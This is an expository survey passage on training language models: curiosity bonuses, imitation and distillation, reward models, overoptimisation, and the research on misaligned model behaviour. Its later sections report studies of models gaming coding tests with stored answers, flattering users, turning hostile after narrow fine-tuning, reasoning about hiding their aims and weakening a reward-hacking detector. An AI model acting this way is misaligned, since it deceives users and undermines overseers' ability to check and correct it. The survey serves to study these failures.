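Sparse rewards are also a problem for language models. When they train on mathematics problems, they often get a reward only if the final answer is right, and one early mistake can ruin a long solution. In 2025 and 2026 researchers therefore began to adapt the bonuses from the Atari work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by whether they measure novelty in single tokens (words or parts of words) or in whole solutions.

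A method called CDE, for example, gives a bonus for perplexity, which is high when the model considered its own words unlikely. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_t$, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

An answer whose tokens each had a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, while random tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, have a perplexity of 50,000. An original proof and a string of nonsense can both be unlikely, and perplexity alone doesn't distinguish them. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model can therefore raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. The model is like an agent that holds the remote control of a noisy television, except that it also produces the noise. A reward for correct answers limits this only if it outweighs the novelty bonus.

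Methods that score whole solutions are meant to avoid the problem. One, i-MENTOR, adapts random network distillation and gives its bonus only to wrong solutions. Another, MERCI, estimates how often the model has produced similar reasoning before. Yang and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such scores capture meaningful novelty, and nobody has compared these methods on a shared benchmark. Go-Explore's idea may transfer to language models more easily. A language model's task state is just the text so far, so a program can return to any point in a solution by reusing the text up to that point. FR3E does this at the points where the model was least certain what to write next.

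*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, argues against calling any of this curiosity if the score depends only on the model's own output, because a model can be unsure how to phrase something without being ignorant about the world. The paper would reserve the word for a system that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions that should improve them further, and keeps what it learns. A curious agent studying a new material would run the experiment that would best distinguish between its competing hypotheses, whereas current agents tend to generate many ideas and test them in arbitrary order.

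Language models can adapt to what they read without changing their weights, and Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether this could provide a reward for learning. They measure how much seeing one observation improves a model's predictions of later ones. In experiments where each result depends only on the action and the unknown facts, this reward approaches the true information gain as the sequence gets longer. It can fail in other settings because an observation can help with the next prediction without teaching the model anything lasting. For example, seeing a bicycle at a corner helps predict where it will be a second later, even for someone who already knows exactly how bicycles move. They prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can avoid this kind of error in every environment.

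### Curiosity as a safety plan

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest approach was to build an AI that is "maximally curious" and seeks the truth. He reasoned that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would have a reason to keep people around because it would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth with people on it is more interesting than Mars.

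The writer Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He argued that being interesting to an AI doesn't guarantee people good treatment, because the AI might learn more from a few scanned brains in strange simulations than from billions of people living as they please. He also doubted that anyone could reliably give an AI this goal, because training might produce something that only resembles curiosity, much as the agent trained to reach a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead.

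The experiments offer some support for Musk's view. Curious agents in Super Mario Bros. learned to avoid dying because death returned them to a familiar starting point, so seeking novelty can sometimes lead an agent to protect the source of that novelty. But this worked because of how the game restarts. A reward for learning about people would also shrink as the AI got better at predicting them. The AI could then get more reward by putting people into situations they are rarely in, many of which are rare because people avoid them.

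## Language models as imitators of human writing, from 2019

A language model learns to predict a writer's next token in the same way that ALVINN learned to predict a driver's next movement of the steering wheel. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an action only adds that token to the end of the text. After "The color of the sky", for example, the model might choose "is" and then "blue". The reward is missing, because web pages don't come with scores.

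OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web text with the now standard objective of making each next token as probable as possible. Foster and colleagues point out that this is exactly behaviour cloning with the log loss. Some researchers had speculated that a language model's errors must compound in long texts. Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests that the objective doesn't cause these errors, and that they come from the network's design, the data or the training procedure. But the theorem assumes that the model can represent the behaviour of the people it imitates, and those people could use what they observed in the world as well as the text available to the model.

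Web text has millions of demonstrators, many of whom are wrong, rude or writing fiction. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. The training objective stays the same, but the developers choose the demonstrators. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes imitation as the main method in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Imitation also affects later training on human preferences, which often penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

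### A teacher that grades the student's own text

A small model can learn with little compute by imitating a large one, a method called distillation. In the simplest version, the large model (the teacher) writes answers and the small one (the student) trains on them. The student then learns to continue only partial answers that the teacher would write, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

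Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated this as the problem that DAgger had addressed in 2011. In their method, the student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid y_{<n},x)\big)\Big],$$

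where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $L$ is the answer's length, and $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. The method needs a student that already writes reasonably well, so Agarwal and colleagues started with fine-tuned ones. Their students were about 4 to 38 times smaller than the teacher. On average, on-policy distillation improved them about twice as much as earlier kinds of distillation did: 2.1 times as much in summarising, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

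Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence changes what a limited student learns. The order in the formula pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, even if it then also produces text the teacher never would. The reverse order pushes it to concentrate on some of what the teacher is likely to write, so its answers are less varied.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which names DAgger as an inspiration, uses the reverse order and turns it into a reward for each token:

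$$r_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p_S(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the reward is $\log 0.05\approx-3$. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. In one example, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treats the question as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The reward penalises the tokens where the student's reasoning first goes wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the reasoning before it.

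Reinforcement learning gives each answer a single score, so it needs many more attempts than on-policy distillation to find a mistake. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" compares the two methods on competition mathematics problems. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher model.

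The method can also merge several specialist models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other areas, then distilling these teachers into a single student. It used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports a student that matched or beat its best teacher in most areas.

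When a task takes many steps, a weak student may fail so early that the teacher has only hopeless attempts to grade. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, went back to DAgger's option of letting the teacher take some of the turns. The methods then differ as follows:

| Method | Who takes the earlier steps | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's work | Teacher | The teacher's next step |
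| Reinforcement learning | Student | One score at the end |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens |
| DAgger for language models | Both | The step the teacher would take |

Li and colleagues trained two small models to fix bugs in real software. On a standard test, the larger model solved 29.8% of tasks when trained with DAgger and 26.2% with on-policy distillation, while the smaller one solved 27.3% and 23.4%. On another set of 100 tasks, DAgger led by only 3 tasks for one model and 1 for the other, so that set adds little evidence. DAgger is also practical because the teacher only has to write its next step, so the method works even with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

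Thinking Machines calls the distillation reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. This is true, but the reward makes the teacher's behaviour, including any faults, the specified objective.

### Copying false beliefs

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They wanted to find imitative falsehoods. These are false answers that are likely in the training text, so a model that gives one is doing well at its specified objective.

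Suppose 60% of relevant web pages say that a smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A perfect imitator gives that answer a probability of 60%. If it always writes the most likely text, as the models did in the main test, it repeats the superstition every time. Choosing the most likely move helped Maia's weakest chess networks avoid individual players' mistakes, but this method doesn't prevent mistakes that most people share.

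The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as a true answer, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. Larger models were generally less truthful, and the largest in one family did 17% worse than a model 60 times smaller. When asked about the mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, while the largest answered that breaking it would bring seven years of bad luck.

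The researchers had kept more than half of the questions because GPT-3 had trouble with them, so odd wording could partly explain the low scores. But larger models did better than smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the low scores.

A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence that a model is truthful. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports signs of contamination, meaning that models may have trained on the test. The test's multiple-choice answers can also contain clues. Two of the original researchers helped release a revised version in January 2025, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) is about removing surface features that leak the answers in truthfulness tests. Researchers still use the questions to compare a model before and after further training. In *Overtrained,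 Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), for example, GPT-4o scored 19.5 percentage points lower after training on examples of insecure code, although none of the questions were about programming.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards, when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or spoke of taking over the world.

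It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for producing interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how general the effect was.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls for this result. The hostile answers didn't appear after training on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause them. They also didn't appear after training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. That code was just as unsafe, but writing it didn't betray the user.

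In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

They propose that the model had already learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that the bad advice strengthened the malicious ones. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. One of the 2.1 million parts, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made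 the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar parts in four other models. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these parts and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better to begin with worsened more, which fits this explanation, though such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Both may happen together, since Vetter and colleagues saw features related to safety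 weaken as the malicious ones grew stronger.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on the insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion adjustable numbers, became more misaligned both times than copies trained on secure code. But in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues produced strong effects in models with just 7 to 14 billion by training them on bad advice and other harmful answers, so insecure code seems to be a relatively weak trigger for misalignment.

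Askin and colleagues also varied the subject and the type of request separately. Misalignment spread easily from medicine to finance or sport, but less easily from giving advice to writing summaries. A likely reason is that some requests leave little room for a harmful answer that still makes sense.

In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training before it emerged and kept at least 90% of the model's new skill at writing insecure code. So a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong examples of models that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. Both findings can be true if a model learns most of the skill early and becomes broadly misaligned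 later, as training reduces its remaining errors.

Some of the measurements are fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, along with any general loss of ability, because a single rate can hide large differences.

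The cures can also seem to work better than they do. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 good examples, at least as measured by their test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. When told to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some models still failed in this way after training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour.

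The educational control had the same weakness. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had asked for, gave misaligned answers when the test questions resembled those requests. These models are like the CoinRun agent, which seemed to have learned the right goal until the researchers moved the coin.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Insecure code is at least visibly bad. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it:

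1. They told a model to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removed anything that referred to the trait.
4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, trained on the numbers.

The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. If $h$ is the model's internal activity, the instruction to love an animal shifts it on average by

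$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral},x)\big].$$

This shift makes the model talk about the animal and also changes its choice of numbers in arbitrary ways. A student with the same internal structure can reproduce those choices by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for the animal. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the shift directly had no effect on a model's stated preference, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either.

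Cloud and colleagues' experiments and theory suggested that the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. If they do, then under certain conditions a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends the requirement of shared starting weights and notes that shuffling the numbers had destroyed the effect.

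Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small students and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
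| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is the percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurs but is usually weak. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched the teacher's only in frequency. In one family of models, these kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so the signal doesn't always depend on the order of the numbers.

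On-policy distillation can pass misalignment from a teacher model to a student, even though the student trains only on text it wrote itself. Askin and colleagues tested this with a misaligned teacher and harmless prompts, and the student became more misaligned than one trained on the teacher's answers. The teacher's probabilities for the student's words were enough to make the student misaligned. Filtering the text can't prevent this transfer, so developers who use distillation need to know whether the teacher is safe.

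### Is imitation a safe way to build AI?

One argument for imitation is that a machine imitating a decent person should be about as safe as that person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a version of this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator what to do.

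The insecure code shows why this helps. Suppose one model of the programmer is "writes bad code but is otherwise helpful" and another is "malicious". Asked for medical advice, the first would give a good answer every time and the second only 40% of the time. The imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each answer, so it gives a good answer 40% of the time, asks for help the other 60%, and never gives a harmful answer by itself. GPT-4o had no way to ask for help, and sometimes answered as a malicious programmer would.

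Cohen and colleagues prove that an event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator's control remains unlikely under the imitator's, and that the imitator's requests for help become rare. This holds even where mistakes are permanent. But the result requires the demonstrator to be among the models the imitator considers and to be available to answer. Considering every plausible model is far beyond what anyone can compute for a large network.

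David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a network that predicts their decisions well may also have learned to plan. If it learns the planning accurately but gets the goals slightly wrong, the result could be goal misgeneralisation, which is much more dangerous than random mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would ask for help with an unfamiliar choice if its models of the demonstrator made different predictions. Ordinary training produces only one network, so there are no other models to compare it with.

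Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even accurate imitation is risky, because people try to preserve themselves and sometimes deceive others, and a system that copies people will copy these tendencies too. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how far the imitator departs from the demonstrator. A person who lies to keep a job can do limited damage, but a machine with the same habit and much greater abilities could do far more. Bengio and colleagues propose building systems that explain what people write and do without acting like them.

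Some developers now describe their assistants as characters. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a user's code is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is probably just helpful. This difference would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' educational control.

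If this is right, imitation can go well or badly depending on the characters in the training text, and Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems. They leave open whether the character accounts for everything the model does or whether the underlying network could have goals of its own.

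## Inferred and shaped rewards in language models, from 2020

Stories about admirable AI systems may change which character a language model imitates, but imitation alone gives the model no score for how good an answer is. People can often supply one, because picking the better of two summaries is easier than writing a good one. Since 2020, developers have inferred a reward from such choices and trained language models on it. Sun and van der Schaar treat this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because the program observes people's choices and works out a reward that would explain them.

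### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method was first developed for simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train machines on tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Their algorithm runs three processes at once:

1. A policy acts, and reinforcement learning trains it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
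2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A network trains to predict the person's choices. Its scores are the predicted rewards in process 1.

The network in process 3 is called a reward model. Training it requires a behavioural model, and Christiano and colleagues used one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the steps in two clips have total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

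$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the reward model gives one backflip 2.5 points and a clumsier one 1.5, it predicts that the person will choose the first backflip 73% of the time. The prediction uses the maximum-entropy formula for a commuter choosing between two routes. Chess ratings work in a similar way, and a one-point gap here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

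Training reduces $-\log P$ for the choices people made. If the person picks the better backflip, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks the clumsier one, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 comparisons that a program made using the true reward, it did slightly better than learning from that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward was better shaped, because it gave points for behaviour that usually leads to success. Something similar happened in the racing game Enduro, where people gave credit for approaching the next car, while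 the game's score rewarded only overtaking it. The method did worse in some other games. With human judgements, it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The backflip had no reward function to measure the result against. A simulated one-legged robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. It could flip, land upright and do it again.

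When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, a learner playing Pong sometimes avoided losing points but never scored any, so its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had trained only on early play and had captured only part of the true reward. Collecting new comparisons throughout training avoids this, much as DAgger collects expert labels for the situations a learner reaches.

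New comparisons don't help if people can't see what went wrong. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite this as a case of people choosing an option that only appears to match what they want. The reward model may have predicted the choices perfectly, but the behavioural model wrongly assumed that people prefer the clip in which the robot does better.

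### Reward models for text

OpenAI applied the method to summaries in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022, with a model called InstructGPT. Yang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train a language model. Developers first fine-tune a model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each whole answer a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to write answers that score highly.

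To keep the model close to the imitator, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for each answer. This is the same KL penalty that kept game-playing agents close to human play, and $\lambda$ again sets its size. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was under the imitator and $\lambda$ is 0.1, that answer loses $0.1\times\log20\approx0.3$ points. An unusual answer must score well enough to make up for this loss. The penalty also keeps answers similar to those that people compared, where the reward model is most reliable.

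Some methods leave out the separate reward model. The best policy under this penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}e^{R/\lambda}$, so one can work backwards from a policy to the reward it would be best for:

$$R(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A program can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on people's choices.

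### When a higher reward means a worse answer

A reward model is only a proxy for people's judgements, and training against it for too long can make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then trained language models to score highly on the smaller models and measured how the gold model's scores for the answers changed.

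They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

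The number $\alpha$ sets how much the first improvements are worth, and $\beta$ sets how quickly they wear off. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so it is easy to work out an example. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score changes as follows:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
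| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers would be worse here than choosing from 10. The best distance is $\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 answers was a prediction.

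Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons, which a developer would need when deciding how many to pay for.

A larger language model gained less from training against the same reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' simulations, where larger networks often did more harm under a faulty reward. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, and warn that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward might not follow the same pattern.

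The penalty for moving away from the imitator made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, but at any given distance from the imitator the score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues add that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with mean zero and equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has a true score of 2 on average:

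$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true}\mid\text{proxy}=4]=4\times\frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores}+\text{variance of noise}}=2.$$

This is disappointing, but an answer with a proxy score of 6 would still be better, with an average of 3. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For example, if the longer answer is better in every recorded comparison, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Training then produces answers longer than any that were compared, and at some point the extra length stops helping. OpenAI had seen models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

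The methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, as judged by GPT-4, although a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model should help. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model each time, the formula implies a gain of $\beta d\log k$. With $\beta=0.25$, four rounds over a distance of 2 would add about 0.7 points. This assumes the coefficients stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. They also couldn't test what happens when people's judgements are mistaken, because their experiments defined the gold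 model's judgements as correct.

### Flattery

Raters' mistakes become a serious problem when they like an answer for a bad reason. Suppose someone shows a language model a weak business plan. An honest answer is worth 1 point more to that person than a flattering one, but flattery adds 1.5 points to how attractive an answer seems. The person will choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, and a reward model that predicts these choices perfectly will score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. More comparisons would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error, as with any misspecified behavioural model.

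On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. The model praised users excessively and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

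The usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to catch flattery, because it favours the same behaviour as the faulty training signal.

### Automatic checks and rewards for steps

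In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model without relying on people's opinions. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, so flattery doesn't help a wrong answer pass. Yang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with popularising this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

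However, a model can pass a check without doing the task the check is meant to test. If a model has to write a program that sorts lists and the tests contain three lists, it can write code that recognises those three and returns stored answers. The code passes every test but can't sort any other list. This is a simple form of reward hacking, since the specified objective is only to pass the tests.

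Checking a solution only at the end also produces a sparse reward. To give more guidance, developers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues trace the large-scale use of these models to a team that had people label the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Other teams avoid human labeling by having a language model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. One team compared these automatic labels with human ones, found that the automatic labels were often worse, and proposed keeping labels on which the two methods agree.

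Step rewards can act as potential-based shaping if designers use them in the right way. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from the text so far, and set it to zero once the solution ends. Language models usually train with a discount factor of 1, so the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Suppose the chance is 40% before the model starts. In one attempt it rises to 70% and then 90%, and the answer is right. In another it rises to 50%, falls to 10% after a mistake, and the answer is wrong:

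| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final step | Sum of step rewards | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The step rewards add up to −0.4 in both cases, so the right answer is still worth 1 point more. But the learner now gets a signal that the second attempt went wrong at step 2. As with any potential, inaccurate estimates leave the best policy unchanged, as long as $\Phi$ depends only on the text so far.

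Using the chances themselves as rewards would change the best policy. The two intermediate steps of the right solution would earn 1.6 points, while 20 rambling steps with a 50% chance each would earn 10, whether or not the final answer was right. Rewarding every step that a person marks as correct has the same fault, because a correct step can be useless. In both cases the model can earn points by never finishing, as the simulated bicycle did by circling.

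Shaping can't repair a faulty check either. If stored answers pass the tests, a model that stores them will still get the best score.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Learning to cheat on programming exercises can change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that means success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to these cheats. The training didn't reward any other kind of misbehaviour.

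Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests of deception, cooperation with criminals and sabotage. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about hiding its true aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

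When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated on almost every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Similarly, training on insecure code did much less damage when the user had asked for the code to be insecure. The same explanation may apply here, since cheating on request isn't evidence of a bad character.

The experiment shows that the spread can happen with realistic tasks, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and told the model how to cheat. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment along with later work at Anthropic that links reward hacking to cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own.

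Cheating can also spread without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

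Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Agents also carried cheating over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Developers who catch a cheat therefore also need to keep other agents from seeing it.

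None of this shows what the models are trying to do. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. The boat that circled in the lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model is seeking reward if it decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice, even though it behaves as its designers intended. Such a model might cheat if it believed nobody was checking.

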